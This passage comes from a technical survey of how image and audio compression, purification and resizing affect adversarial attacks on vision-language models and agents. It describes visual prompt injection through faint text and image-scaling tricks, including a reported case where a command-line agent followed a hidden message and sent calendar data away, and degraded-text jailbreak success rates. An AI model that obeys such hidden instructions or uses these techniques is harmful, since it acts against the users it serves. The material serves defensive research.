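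Learned codecs can make the same mistake without reusing any patches. Hofer and Böhme (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Miscompressions*, compressed a photo containing the number 2264-7668 with HiFiC. The decompressed version clearly showed 2254-7664, and Google's text recognition returned the same wrong number. JPEG at the same file size made the digits hard to read, so a reader could see that they were unreliable. In another picture, HiFiC turned an 8 into a 6. Hofer and Böhme examined 552 images by eye and found such changes with all five tested codecs, but did not measure how often the changes occur.

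This happens because codecs are trained for realism. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *PICD* that a codec may turn an "a" in a screenshot into a "c" and still count as perfect, as long as the "c" is sharp and fits its surroundings. Natural images contain plenty of the letter "c", so only the distortion term in training penalizes the swap, and that penalty is small because two similar small letters differ in very few pixels.

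Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Enhancing VLM for Compressed Image Understanding*, measured how this affects VLMs. The table shows how much Qwen2.5-VL-7B's scores fell on two benchmarks, averaged across the bitrates tested. OCRBench tests reading and is scored out of 1,000, while SEEDBench tests general image understanding and is scored out of 100.

| Codec | Trained mainly for | Loss on OCRBench | Loss on SEEDBench |
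|---|---|---|---|
| ELIC | Low distortion | 87 | 4.0 |
| MS-ILLM | Realism | 317 | 5.2 |
| HiFiC | Realism | 510 | 7.8 |
| RDEIC | Realism, with diffusion | 400 | 2.2 |
| StableCodec | Realism, with diffusion | 662 | 4.5 |

RDEIC did best on general questions and badly on reading, but the averages exaggerate the contrast because the realistic codecs ran at lower bitrates. With an older Qwen model at 0.21 bits per pixel, ELIC still scored well above MS-ILLM on OCRBench (453 versus 366), but at about 0.12 bits per pixel it scored only slightly above RDEIC (336 versus 327). Heavy compression destroys small text with either kind of codec, though the realistic ones are more likely to replace it with something readable.

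Photo restoration gives the most direct evidence that a model can replace words with shapes that only look like text. *Text-Aware Image Restoration with Diffusion Models* (2025) applied several diffusion models to degraded photos and then ran software that finds and reads words. The software found 29.5% of the words in the degraded photos and 61.9% after restoration with SeeSR, but its score for reading words correctly fell from 24.3 to 20.2. Purifying a screenshot is a similar task when noise has covered small print, although nobody appears to have counted how often purified screenshots contain invented words.

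Many diffusion systems first compress the image with an autoencoder, a pair of networks that shrinks it and expands it again, which can damage text before any denoising starts. *Qwen-Image-VAE-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) tested autoencoders on about 3,000 images full of text and scored how closely the recognized text matched the original, with 1 as a perfect match. Among autoencoders that reduce width and height by a factor of 32, earlier models scored between 0.07 and 0.57, and the report's new model scored 0.86. According to the report, ordinary pixel-by-pixel measures are a poor guide to whether letters remain legible. The diffusion model in Lin and colleagues' tests works directly on pixels, so it avoids this loss.

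Retraining the VLM can't recover lost letters. Zhang and colleagues trained an add-on that helps a model cope with compressed images. For a smaller Qwen2.5 model, it raised the OCRBench score by 53 points with JPEG but by only 1 point with StableCodec. A model can learn to read the partly readable text that JPEG leaves at those settings, but it has nothing to learn from once a codec has replaced a word.

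### Keeping the text out of the codec's hands

Several recent codecs therefore treat text separately. PICD runs text recognition on the screenshot, stores the words and their positions without loss, and uses a diffusion model to redraw them in the compressed picture. *TextBoost* (Wang, Lan and colleagues, 2026) does this only for small letters, because large ones usually stay legible. It improves a standard text-recognition score by up to 60.6% at about the same file size.

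Either design would have an obvious weakness as a security filter, because the text recognizer reads the image before anything has cleaned it. If an attacker can make the recognizer misread a price, or read words that people overlook, the codec will reproduce the result as clear text in its output.

In *TGSR*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) take a more cautious approach to enlarging blurry photos. They trained a detector to spot words that a diffusion model is probably inventing, and in those places they steer the picture back towards a plain, non-generative enlargement, which leaves the word blurred. This raised the precision of text recognition, the share of recognized words that are correct, by up to 17.7 points. An agent is usually better off with a blurred price than a sharp but wrong one, because the blur gives it a reason to zoom in or ask the user.

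The same idea is difficult to apply to purification because a purifier that leaves doubtful text unchanged also leaves any perturbation in the letters. Lin and colleagues' attack on letter strokes shows how much an attacker can do by altering letters. Smoothing those regions instead would remove some of the perturbation, but also some of the text.

Comparing several purified copies might catch some of the errors. If four copies of a screenshot show three different prices, the agent can tell that none of them is reliable. But copies that agree can still be wrong. One of Kriesel's two scanners produced different wrong numbers on each run, while the other repeated the same ones every time. Hofer and Böhme likewise found that errors from CDC, a diffusion codec, persisted when they changed its random noise. If the agent also has access to the page's underlying code, it can check a price against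 the text there, but with a photographed receipt or a remote desktop it has only the image.

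## Faint text, degraded text and images that change when resized

A VLM can follow instructions written in an image as well as those in its prompt, so an attacker can put a command on a web page that an agent may obey when it views a screenshot. Security researchers call this visual prompt injection. A perceptual codec such as JPEG may not remove the text even when people can't see it, because letters are much broader than the pixel-level patterns that JPEG erases best.

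### Instructions in pale letters

In October 2025, Chaikin and Sahib, who work for the browser company Brave, described an attack on Perplexity's AI browser, Comet, in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*. Comet lets users take a screenshot of a page and ask its assistant about it. The researchers hid instructions in an image using faint light blue letters on a yellow background. The assistant extracted the words and did not distinguish them from the user's question, so the instructions could direct the browser's tools.

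Brave, which makes a competing browser, reported the problem to Perplexity on October 1 and published it on October 21. Its account gives no color values or success rate and reports no test of whether people could see the letters. The disclosure shows that the attack worked on a real product, but not how reliably it worked or how visible the letters were.

In *Exploring Typographic Visual Prompts Injection Threats in Cross-Modality Generation Models*, Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2025) measured how faint text can be before models stop reading it. Most of the models they tested could exactly repeat an instruction printed at a brightness of 250 on a white background of 255. However, fainter text was less effective at making models obey. Qwen2.5-VL-72B gave the attacker's answer in 90% of cases when the letters were fully opaque and in 49% when they were 25% opaque.

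Text that a model can still read is harder to hide in a photograph, where texture obscures the letters. In *Image-based Prompt Injection*, Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues (2026) made each letter slightly brighter than the patch of photo behind it. GPT-4-turbo, an older model, never followed the text when the difference was 5 brightness levels, but followed it 15% of the time at 10 levels and 19% at 20.

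Newer models differ widely in how they respond to faint text. *Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) added one line of text to the top of document images to make models call a tool of the attacker's choice, then reduced the line's contrast until it nearly matched the page. The attack's success rate stayed between 77% and 85% against Gemini 3.1 Pro, but fell from 47% to zero against GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

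### Detecting, noticing and reading

A person can miss a hidden message in several ways. The letters may be too faint for the eye to detect. They may be detectable but go unnoticed because the viewer is looking elsewhere. Or the viewer may notice a smudge but be unable to read it.

Codecs model only whether a person can detect a pattern under the viewing conditions of the original visibility tests. Observers in those tests were looking for the pattern, whereas someone skimming a web page misses far more. An attacker who relies on inattention can therefore use text that the codec is supposed to keep.

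For the 2025 study *When Harmful Content Gets Camouflaged*, researchers hid words in pictures by arranging objects or scenery into letters, or by darkening letter-shaped areas. They asked 114 people who did not know about the hidden words whether posts containing these pictures were harmful. These people answered correctly 64–89% of the time, depending on the type of picture and the device. Four other people, who were told to look for words, read 96–98% of them. Many viewers probably overlooked words they could have read, but judgments of harm are an indirect measure of whether people noticed the words, since people can guess correctly or read a word and still judge the post harmless.

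The size of an image also affects whether people can read the text in it. *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (2026) tested images that contain one text drawn in contours and another in shading. At 512 by 512 pixels, ten participants read 99.7% of the contour text and 96.3% of the shading text. At 64 by 64 pixels, they read none of the contour text but 98.7% of the shading text. A single codec setting therefore cannot match what people read at both sizes.

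### What JPEG does to a pale letter

The near-white text in Cheng and colleagues' test is 5 levels darker than the page. Suppose the upright stem of a letter is 2 pixels wide and runs down the middle of an 8×8 block from top to bottom. The block's average coefficient, F(0,0), then changes by 2 × 5 = 10. The stem doesn't vary vertically, so the only other coefficients that change are those for horizontal patterns:

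|F(u,0)| = √2 · 5 · |cos(7uπ/16) + cos(9uπ/16)|

The two cosines cancel when u is odd, which leaves three patterns. The table compares the changes with the steps in the standard's example brightness table.

| Coefficient | Change | Step at quality 50 | Change after rounding | Step at quality 10 | Change after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F(0,0), the average | 10.0 | 16 | One step or none | 80 | None |
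| F(2,0) | 13.1 | 10 | 10 | 50 | None |
| F(4,0) | 10.0 | 24 | None | 120 | None |
| F(6,0) | 5.4 | 51 | None | 255 | None |

On a blank page the clean pattern coefficients are all zero, so the rest of the picture doesn't affect whether the stem's shape survives. At quality 50, the broadest of the three patterns survives, and the stem appears as a blurred band about 3 levels darker than the sides of the block. At quality 10, the stem disappears. By the same calculation, quality 10 erases any 2-pixel stem up to 9 levels darker than white, wherever it falls in the block.

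Between these settings, a shift of one pixel can determine whether the stem survives. At quality 20, the step for F(2,0) is 25, so the change of 13.1 is just over half a step and rounds up to 25, which strengthens the stem's main pattern. If the stem moves one pixel to the side, the same compression erases it.

Compression erases faint color differences more easily than brightness differences. Suppose the stem differs from the page only by 10 levels of blue, which raises Cb by 5 and brightness by about 1. If the encoder averages colors over two-by-two squares, the stem becomes about one color value wide, and no pattern coefficient in the Cb plane changes by more than 7. The smallest quantization step for those coefficients at quality 50 is 18, so the colored shape disappears. The small change in brightness disappears too.

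Larger color differences survive. At quality 50, the stem's shape begins to survive in the Cb plane at a difference of 13 to 26 levels of blue, depending on its position. At quality 10, the difference must be five times as large. Brave's letters can't be checked this way without their color values. But light blue and yellow differ mainly in their blue value, and letters that look blue against yellow must usually differ by well over 26 levels, so Brave's letters would probably have survived compression at quality 50.

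An operator could choose quality 10 to remove near-white text, but that setting also damages pale text that belongs on the page. Small print at a brightness of 230 on white, with stems 1 pixel wide and 4 pixels apart, changes any pattern coefficient by at most 50. The pattern that changes most has a step of 120, so rounding removes it. In two of the four positions the stems can take within a block, rounding also removes all the other patterns and leaves a flat, slightly gray area. In the other two positions, two broader patterns round up to a full step, and the evenly spaced stems become uneven bands.

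Darker text survives, but with less detail. Many interfaces show inactive buttons or hints in a gray of about 204, 51 levels below white. At that contrast the stems leave a visible trace, but a small 6 and a small 8 may differ only by a piece of stroke 1 pixel wide and 2 pixels high. That piece changes each coefficient by at most about 23, and the smallest quantization step at quality 10 is 50, so the two digits can come out looking nearly the same. JPEG compression can't selectively remove a pale malicious instruction and keep a pale shipping charge of the same size and contrast.

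Nobody appears to have published a test of JPEG or a learned codec against text too faint for people to see. In the closest test, Chen and colleagues compressed images containing their line of text at its normal, legible contrast. The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

| Filter | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| JPEG at low quality | 21% | 24% | 65% |
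| Halving the resolution and enlarging again | 4% | 25% | 57% |

Chen and colleagues do not report the JPEG quality or the loss of accuracy on clean documents. They also adjusted the attack's wording over as many as 1,600 queries per image without accounting for these filters. An attacker who included the filter in those queries would probably do better.

### Text too degraded to read

People find tiny or blurred text harder to read than to notice. *Reading Between the Pixels* (Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg, 2026), a study by Cisco researchers, tested how models handle it. The researchers turned 1,000 harmful requests into images of black text on white, each 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. They told four VLMs to follow the instructions in the images and counted how often each one complied.

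Most attacks failed when the text was set in a 6-pixel font. At that size, GPT-4o complied with 0.3% of the requests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 1.2%, Mistral Large 3 with 15.0% and Qwen3-VL-4B with 23.9%. Increasing the font size beyond about 10 pixels made little further difference. Heavy blur on 20-pixel text reduced Claude's compliance rate to 0.7%, but Mistral and Qwen3-VL still complied with about a quarter of the requests.

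A second study, *One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes* (Balakrishnan and Mendapara, 2026), tried to make degraded text work again. Embedding models turn images and sentences into lists of numbers that are close together when the meanings match. The researchers altered each degraded image, by up to 32 levels per color value, to bring it closer to the original sentence in four publicly available embedding models. They did not use the target VLMs to find these changes. The table shows what percentage of 50 requests succeeded before and after the change.

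| Degraded text | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral Large 3 | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6-pixel font | 0 → 2 | 0 → 2 | 44 → 58 | 54 → 64 |
| 8-pixel font | 0 → 10 | 0 → 8 | 88 → 82 | 68 → 64 |
| Rotated 90° | 0 → 16 | 0 → 22 | 78 → 72 | 40 → 54 |
| Blur, noise and low contrast | 0 → 8 | 0 → 14 | 86 → 74 | 76 → 64 |
| Heavy blur | 0 → 10 | 0 → 28 | 52 → 72 | 44 → 54 |

GPT-4o and Claude scored zero because the researchers kept only requests that both models followed as plain text but not as a degraded image. Each request is worth 2 points. Any change could only raise these two models' scores, and some of the increase might come from ordinary variation in their answers.

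With the 6-pixel font, GPT-4o failed to read the text in 35 of 50 cases before the perturbation and in 10 afterward. Its refusals rose from 10 to 28, so the perturbation made the text readable, but the model's safety training then stopped most of the requests. That training would protect less against an instruction that looks harmless, such as choosing a particular hotel.

Cisco's *Reading Between the Pixels*, a blog post about the second study, describes the altered images as readable to the model but not to people. None of the Cisco publications includes a test with human readers. Rotated text is easy for people to read, and a change of up to 32 levels can be plainly visible as noise. The claim is more plausible for heavy blur and the smallest font, but it is still an assumption.

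Cisco did not test compression either. JPEG would probably preserve heavily blurred text, because the blur has already removed the fine patterns that JPEG discards. Cisco's heavy blur reduces a wave pattern that repeats every 16 pixels to about 15% of its strength and almost eliminates finer ones. The added perturbation may also survive. If it spreads evenly over all the wave patterns, a change of 32 levels exceeds half of JPEG's rounding step for each pattern at quality 75.

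### Messages that appear when software shrinks an image

Image-scaling attacks hide a message that appears only when software shrinks the picture. *Certified Interface Aliases* (Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to Xiao and colleagues (2019) and cites an analysis of why it works by Quiring and colleagues (2020). The 2019 and 2020 studies examined older computer vision systems, but many AI products still shrink large images before a model processes them.

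The simplest way to shrink a picture to a quarter of its width and height is to keep one pixel from every 4×4 square. An attacker who sets those pixels controls the entire small picture but changes only about 6% of the large one. At full size, the changed pixels look like scattered specks.

Better methods combine neighboring pixels but often give them unequal weight. Bicubic scaling, a common method, calculates each new pixel from a 4×4 group in the original. If the software shrinks a picture to an eighth of its width and height without smoothing it first, it uses 16 of every 64 pixels and gives some of those far more weight than others. The attacker changes the pixels with the most weight.

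*Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes using the method against several Google products, including the Gemini command-line tool, Vertex AI Studio and Google Assistant. In one picture, small changes to a dark area made the background turn red when the image was shrunk, while the letters stayed black. The command-line tool followed the hidden message and sent the user's calendar data to another email address. It did this without requesting confirmation because its settings automatically approved all actions of a connected service.

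Compressing the image before shrinking it might help here, because low-quality JPEG weakens the many fine patterns that isolated bright pixels contain. After shrinking, the message consists of readable letters, which a codec is supposed to keep. Trail of Bits does not report testing either order. The company advises developers to limit the size of uploads instead of shrinking them, and to show users what the model receives whenever software changes an image. Vertex AI Studio displayed the original picture, so users could not see the message.

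Another type of hidden text does not depend on individual pixels. In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to form letters from the light and dark areas of textured scenes, such as foliage or woven fabric. They counted a success when a model reported the message in a smaller copy of the image but not at 512 by 512 pixels. The average success rate across four commercial models was 58.8% at 64 by 64 pixels, 17.7% at 128, 6.9% at 224 and 5.6% at 336.

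JPEG compression at quality 75 followed by resampling had no effect on this attack. In a separate test with an open model, the attack succeeded 68% of the time without a filter and 69% with it. Shrinking an image from 512 to 64 pixels reduces each 8×8 block to roughly its average, which is also the value JPEG stores most precisely. A codec mild enough to keep the picture recognizable therefore also preserves the message.

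Zhao and colleagues don't claim that their letters are invisible to people, who may well be able to read them by squinting. *When MLLMs miss what humans read* (2026) collected 1,076 images from content moderation in which people could read text formed by coarse shapes. In its examples, GPT, Gemini and Claude reported no text. Shrinking the images helped models find only some of the words.

The danger to current agents seems limited. Developers often shrink screenshots only slightly, while Zhao and colleagues' attack rarely worked unless the image became several times smaller. In their tests, web agents took actions related to the hidden message in about 4% of cases, compared with about 2% for images from a simpler generator.

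They also built a detector, ScaleGuard, that compares the text a model finds in the full-size picture with the text it finds in nine smaller copies. It rejects the picture if words appear consistently in the smaller copies but not at full size. This reduced the attack's success rate from 61.4% to 24.3%, and from 42.5% to 15.0% when the attacker had trained against the detector. ScaleGuard rejected none of the 110 clean pictures in these tests, but those were not ordinary screenshots. It also requires the model to read ten versions of each picture.

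Showing people a preview of the model's actual input is a more general safeguard against messages that appear on resizing. Participants in *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* could read nearly all the shading text at 64 by 64 pixels, so a user who looked at such a preview would probably see the message. The preview would help little against Brave's pale letters, which are just as faint in it, and not at all when an agent works unattended.

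Shrinking an image can also hide a difference that people see clearly. Equal and opposite changes to neighboring pixels can cancel out, as they can when JPEG averages color values. Cakiroglu and colleagues used such cancellations to build pairs of images that have different correct answers but reach the model as identical numbers. Their method could produce these pairs for 17 of the 20 resizing setups they examined. A model can't tell the two images apart however much it reasons, and a user would have to compare the preview closely with the original to notice what had disappeared.

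## What perfect separation would require, with evidence from watermarks and audio

When resizing turns two visibly different pictures into identical numbers, the model loses a distinction that people can see. An ideal perceptual filter would merge only pictures that people cannot tell apart, and it would merge all of those. For a filter f and any two images x and y, the rule would be:

if people cannot tell x from y, then f(x) = f(y)

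An invisible perturbation could not get through such a filter, because the altered photo and the original would come out the same. *On The Limits of Steganography* (Anderson and Petitcolas, 1998) describes lossy compression in similar terms. (Steganography means hiding a message in something that looks innocent, such as a photo.) If several versions of a picture have the same meaning or effect, a compressor needs to keep only one. But the paper notes that someone can create a series of images in which each differs imperceptibly from the next, while the first and last are clearly different. Such a series makes the rule useless in practice.

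### Why the exact rule fails

Suppose that viewers cannot see a one-level difference between plain gray squares with brightness levels from 0 to 255. The rule then requires the same output for levels 100 and 101, for 101 and 102, and so on. The filter therefore has to return the same output for level 140 as for level 100, even though the square at 140 is clearly lighter. The same steps extend down to 0 and up to 255, so black and white must also produce the same output.

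A useful filter therefore has to break the rule somewhere, as JPEG does at its rounding boundaries. If a filter rounds each square to the nearest multiple of 16, level 103 becomes 96 and level 104 becomes 112, so two squares that looked identical end up 16 levels apart. Rounding to multiples of 64 leaves a quarter as many boundaries but makes each jump four times as large, because the jumps must add up to the whole distance from black to white.

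A photo contains many such values, which gives an attacker many chances. With steps of 16 levels, a shift of 2 levels crosses a boundary in one area out of eight on average. If a picture has 100 areas with unrelated brightness, the chance that the shift crosses no boundary in any of them is about 1 in 600,000.

The argument also applies to the whole system of filter, model and decision. Suppose an agent buys a product when it sees one photo and rejects it when it sees another. A crossfade between the two photos in 255 steps changes each color value by at most one level per step. However well the agent is trained, its decision has to flip between two consecutive pictures that look the same.

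### What a margin or random noise can rescue

A person who has to call each gray square "light" or "dark" will also switch at some point, and nobody would call that a security flaw. Where the boundary lies matters more than whether it exists. The crossfade guarantees one vulnerable pair of pictures, but both may be blends of two products, which no shop would display.

A weaker rule is therefore more realistic. The system should give the same answer for an ordinary image after any change that people would not notice, but it may fail on rare, ambiguous images. For example, if a system only has to tell dark squares below brightness level 50 from light ones above 200, and it sets the boundary at 125, an attacker has to change a square by at least 75 levels, which anyone would see. The margin is much smaller for small print.

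A general-purpose codec has to preserve shades throughout the range because the distinctions the agent will need aren't known in advance, so it ends up with boundaries everywhere. This puts it at a disadvantage to a model trained for one task, which can place its boundaries in the gaps between the right answers.

Random noise helps in a different way. Suppose the system adds noise with a standard deviation of 20 levels to each square, then calls it light if the result is above 103.5. It calls level 103 light 49% of the time and level 104 light 51% of the time, so an unnoticeable change shifts the odds slightly instead of reversing the answer. But it also calls level 94 light 32% of the time and level 114 light only 70% of the time, although people can easily tell these two apart. Taking a majority vote over many noisy copies makes these clear cases reliable again, but it also restores the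 sharp boundary at 103.5.

### Filters that ignore too much

A filter that merges more images leaves the attacker fewer boundaries to cross, but it may also merge images with different correct answers. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020; separate from Tramèr's 2020 work on adaptive attacks) describes the two opposite failures behind this tradeoff. A model is too sensitive if its output changes when the correct answer has not, and too invariant if its output stays the same when the correct answer has changed.

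Designers usually try to make a model ignore every change up to some size. But some meaningful changes are smaller than some meaningless ones, so a limit large enough to cover all the meaningless changes also makes the model ignore some meaningful ones. With a smaller limit, the larger meaningless changes can still affect the model.

Avoiding this would require a distance measure that always ranks meaningless changes as smaller than meaningful ones. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building one is as hard as solving the task itself, because anyone who had it could classify a new image by finding the nearest labeled example. Codec designers measure visibility, which doesn't give this ranking. Removing the decimal point from a price is barely visible but can change the price a hundredfold, whereas a new background is obvious even though the product stays the same.

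Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated the problem on a classifier of handwritten digits. Its designers had proved that 87% of test digits would keep their correct label under any change of up to 0.4 of the brightness range, or 102 levels. The proof was correct, but changes within that limit can turn one digit into another. Tramèr's team altered digits within the limit so that people would read a different number, and asked 40 people to label them. On 100 digits altered automatically, the classifier gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On 50 digits that one researcher altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time.

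A budget of 102 levels is far larger than most attacks on agents use. The researchers used simple digits because nobody had built a comparably robust model for photographs. They do cite another group's perturbation that made a photo of a cat look like a printed shower curtain with a budget of 16/255, the same as in the WebMirage attack. A screenshot filter would make the corresponding error if it compressed an image so strongly that a small gray 6 and 8 looked alike.

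### Would perfect compression leave anywhere to hide?

Real codecs leave some invisible detail in the file, and a better codec might not solve this. Anderson and Petitcolas consider what would happen if compression were perfect. Information theorists often assume that any source can be compressed until no redundancy is left. If a black box did this for audio recordings, for example, the compressed recordings would be dense among all bit strings of the same length. Someone could then encrypt a secret message, run the resulting bits through the decompressor and get an acceptable recording.

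They stress that this is not a rigorous proof, because a device might turn a random string of n bits into the right type of object with only a probability polynomial in 1/n. Many results in information theory would still hold for such a device, but the argument about hiding would fail. They conclude that practical steganography is an issue only where compression is inefficient. With efficient compression, hiding information would usually be "either trivial or impossible, depending on the context."

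For a shop, the two cases might correspond to whether the seller can choose the photo. A seller who has to use one particular photo would have no spare bits in it for a hidden signal, but one who can choose could encode the signal in the choice of background, lighting or arrangement of objects, which even a perfect codec would have to preserve.

Actual codecs fall between these cases. Anderson had already observed in *Stretching the Limits of Steganography* that the theoretical security of hidden messages depends on how inefficient practical compression is. In the 1998 paper's audio example, a mark can be just strong enough to survive MPEG compression and still too faint for people to hear.

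Anderson and Petitcolas also considered a censor who alters every message that passes through. If the sender can add some noise without spoiling a picture, so can the censor. If the part of a picture that can change without spoiling it is fully separable from the content, and the censor understands the pictures as well as the sender does, the censor can replace that part, and any message hidden there, with noise. Attempts to remove watermarks test how separable the two are in practice.

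### Invisible watermarks as a test

An invisible watermark is a pattern that software adds to a picture so that other software can later identify where the picture came from. It is a machine-only signal by design, and such signals are common. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google had put its watermark on more than ten billion images and video frames.

*Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2023) tested ways to remove four watermarks from 500 photographs and 500 generated images. It used two learned codecs, one of them from the paper that introduced Hyperprior, and a diffusion model that works much like DiffPure. Both approaches removed three of the watermarks more than 99% of the time. The diffusion model kept the images sharper than the codecs, which blurred them somewhat.

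The fourth watermark, StegaStamp, survived best. It resisted the codecs, and the diffusion model removed it only with a lot of added noise. But it was also the easiest of the four to see. By the paper's quality scores, it changes a typical color value in a photograph by almost 10 levels, compared with 2 to 3 for the others, and it leaves visible blurring.

### What the removal theorem guarantees

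Zhao and colleagues also proved a limit on what any detector can do after the picture has gone through this process. Let Δ be the size of the watermark, computed as the square root of the sum of all squared changes. The remover converts the image to some numerical representation and adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to each number. L is the factor by which the representation stretches or shrinks the watermark. A detector that raises false alarms on a share a of unmarked images must then miss at least this share of marked ones:

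Φ( Φ⁻¹(1 − a) − LΔ/σ )

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If LΔ equals σ and the false-alarm rate on unmarked images is capped at 1%, the detector can catch at most about 9% of marked images.

The same inequality applies if an agent's decision replaces the detector's. Suppose an agent picks a product 20% of the time when it sees the clean photo through this filter. With LΔ equal to σ, no perturbation of that size could raise the rate above 56%. Doubling the noise would lower that limit to 37%. These limits would hold even against an attacker who knew everything about the filter except its random draws, whereas a failed attack doesn't rule out a stronger one.

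The required noise is enormous because Δ adds up over the whole picture, while σ applies to each number separately. The altered product photo in Seip and Hein's webshop has 103,620 color values, so a typical change of one level per value gives a Δ of about 322. If the filter added noise directly to the pixels, the noise would need a standard deviation of about 322 levels, more than the range from black to white. Much weaker noise removes watermarks in practice, probably because the theorem also has to cover a detector that knows the original picture and the exact watermark.

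A representation that shrinks the perturbation would reduce the noise required, and neural networks did shrink the watermarks in the experiments. But Zhao and colleagues warn that L could be far above 1 if a watermark happened to line up with an adversarial perturbation of the network. An informed attacker on an agent would look for such a perturbation.

The guarantee also depends on fresh random noise, which Zhao and colleagues call critical. They say the theorem does not strictly cover the learned codecs they tested, whose noise depends on the image. A deterministic codec that only rounds has no such guarantee.

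### Why some marks survive

Later work supports the finding that regeneration removes faint marks. *Diffusion-Based Image Editing* (2025) reports that diffusion attacks often reduced successful decoding to 0–5%, with little visible change. *ONRW* (2026) tested several existing watermarks against seven learned compressors, and three of the watermarks fell below 70% extraction accuracy even under light compression. The new watermark it introduces held up better. The watermark remover *Disentangle and Drop* (2026) splits each image into its content and a remainder, then suppresses the remainder. With one setting, it performed competitively on seven families of watermarks. Adding more noise raised the removal scores, but partly by damaging the picture.

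Ordinary compression is less effective than regeneration at removing watermarks. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) notes that watermarks usually survive recompression and changes of file format, while a regeneration method won a 2024 watermark-removal contest. Designers expect JPEG and often train their watermarks to withstand it. Regeneration worked so well partly because the designers of the tested watermarks had not prepared for it. As evidence about filters, these results therefore resemble tests against attackers who have not prepared for the filter.

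Tree-Ring, a watermark for generated pictures, survived both learned codecs and diffusion at the strengths tested, with detectors still finding it in at least 99.4% of pictures. It puts a pattern into the random noise from which a diffusion model starts, which affects the whole picture. A picture of an astronaut on a horse keeps its subject, but its composition differs visibly from the unmarked version.

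The theorem doesn't rule this out, because the marked and unmarked pictures are far apart and Δ is very large. A viewer who sees only the marked picture has nothing to compare it with and no reason to suspect a signal. A filter would have to change things that people see to remove the mark. Attackers who can choose or generate their own product photos can hide a signal in the same way.

### Removing what people cannot hear

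Speech recognition allows a more direct test, because models of human hearing are well developed and researchers have built them into a recognizer. In *Dompteur*, Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021) added two filters to Kaldi, an open-source speech recognizer. The first removes every component of a recording that is too quiet to hear, including sounds that louder ones mask. The second keeps only frequencies from 200 to 7,000 hertz. They then retrained the recognizer from scratch on filtered speech.

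The original recognizer had been using sounds that people can't hear. Removing those sounds without retraining it raised its error rate on ordinary speech from 5.90 to 8.74 per 100 words. After retraining, the filtered system made 6.10 errors per 100 words. Most of the information that only the machine had used was therefore replaceable, at least for someone able to retrain the model.

In the security test, the attacker knew the whole system and could add as much noise as needed. The attacker tried to make the system transcribe 50 recordings of other sentences as "send secret financial report." Eisenhofer and colleagues also tried stricter filters, which removed sounds up to a set number of decibels above the hearing threshold. The table combines the best results from four search settings. The last column shows how much louder the speech was than the perturbation, so negative values mean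 the perturbation was louder.

| Sounds removed | Successful attacks | Speech relative to perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| None, attack hidden below the hearing threshold | 37 of 50 | 8.7 dB |
| None, attack not hidden | 50 of 50 | 5.8 dB |
| Below the hearing threshold | 50 of 50 | 3.4 dB |
| Up to 6 dB above it | 46 of 50 | −4.7 dB |
| Up to 9 dB above it | 27 of 50 | −7.1 dB |
| Up to 12 dB above it | 2 of 50 | −15.6 dB |
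| Up to 14 dB above it | 0 of 50 | No successes |

Attacks hidden entirely below the hearing threshold never worked on the filtered system. But when the attacker adapted, a filter set exactly at the threshold stopped none of the 50 attacks and made the perturbations only about 5 dB louder than the hidden ones. Successful attacks became rare only when the filter also removed sounds people can hear. A filter set 12 dB above the threshold removes sounds with up to 16 times the energy of the faintest audible ones.

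The paper's headline figure, an average noise increase of 24.33 dB, matches the 12 dB setting, so it is an average over just two successful attacks. At 14 dB the attacker failed every time, but the system made 7.83 errors per 100 words on ordinary speech. Eisenhofer and colleagues warn that other recordings or better searches might still produce working attacks.

Attacks were easier to hide in music. With the filter set at the hearing threshold, all 50 such attacks succeeded, and their perturbations were quieter relative to the music than those in unhidden attacks on the original recognizer.

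### Making attacks perceptible

Eisenhofer and colleagues accept that some attacks will succeed, but want those attacks to require changes that people can hear. Unlike the exact rule, this goal is compatible with a chain of imperceptible steps. Someone can turn a recording of "play the Beatles" into "unlock the front door" one inaudible step at a time without defeating this goal, as long as the recognizer's answer changes only after the total difference has become audible.

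To check that people would hear the difference, the researchers had 355 participants rate the sound quality of original and attacked recordings. Participants rated attacks on the filtered system as noticeably worse. But they could compare each recording with the original, and they rated only its quality, not whether anything seemed suspicious. A customer-service worker might blame the same noise on a bad phone line. The researchers' more demanding long-term goal is to make attacks require such extensive changes that a listener hears the attacker's command itself.

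Perceptible attacks are also safer only if somebody is listening, just as visible ones are safer only if somebody looks.

### Codecs in front of newer audio models

In recent tests on audio, as with images, compression worked well against attackers who had not prepared for it and much less well against those who had. *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2025) describes attacks on language models that accept audio input. EnCodec, a learned audio codec, stopped almost every attack, but the paper warns that an attacker who knew about such a filter could design around it.

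In *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026) passed audio through codecs before it reached Whisper, a widely used speech recognizer. An attack designed without accounting for the codec raised Whisper's errors from about 5 to 38 per 100 words. Three learned codecs reduced this to between 9 and 11, while the conventional formats MP3 and Opus reduced it only to 19 to 20.

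They then tried the simplest form of BPDA, the substitute-gradient method. It caused only about 7 errors per 100 words with the learned codecs, even with a budget five times as large, which suggests gradient masking, as with Hyperprior. A third attack, which used a smooth version of the codec's rounding, caused many more errors and largely removed the apparent advantage of medium compression.

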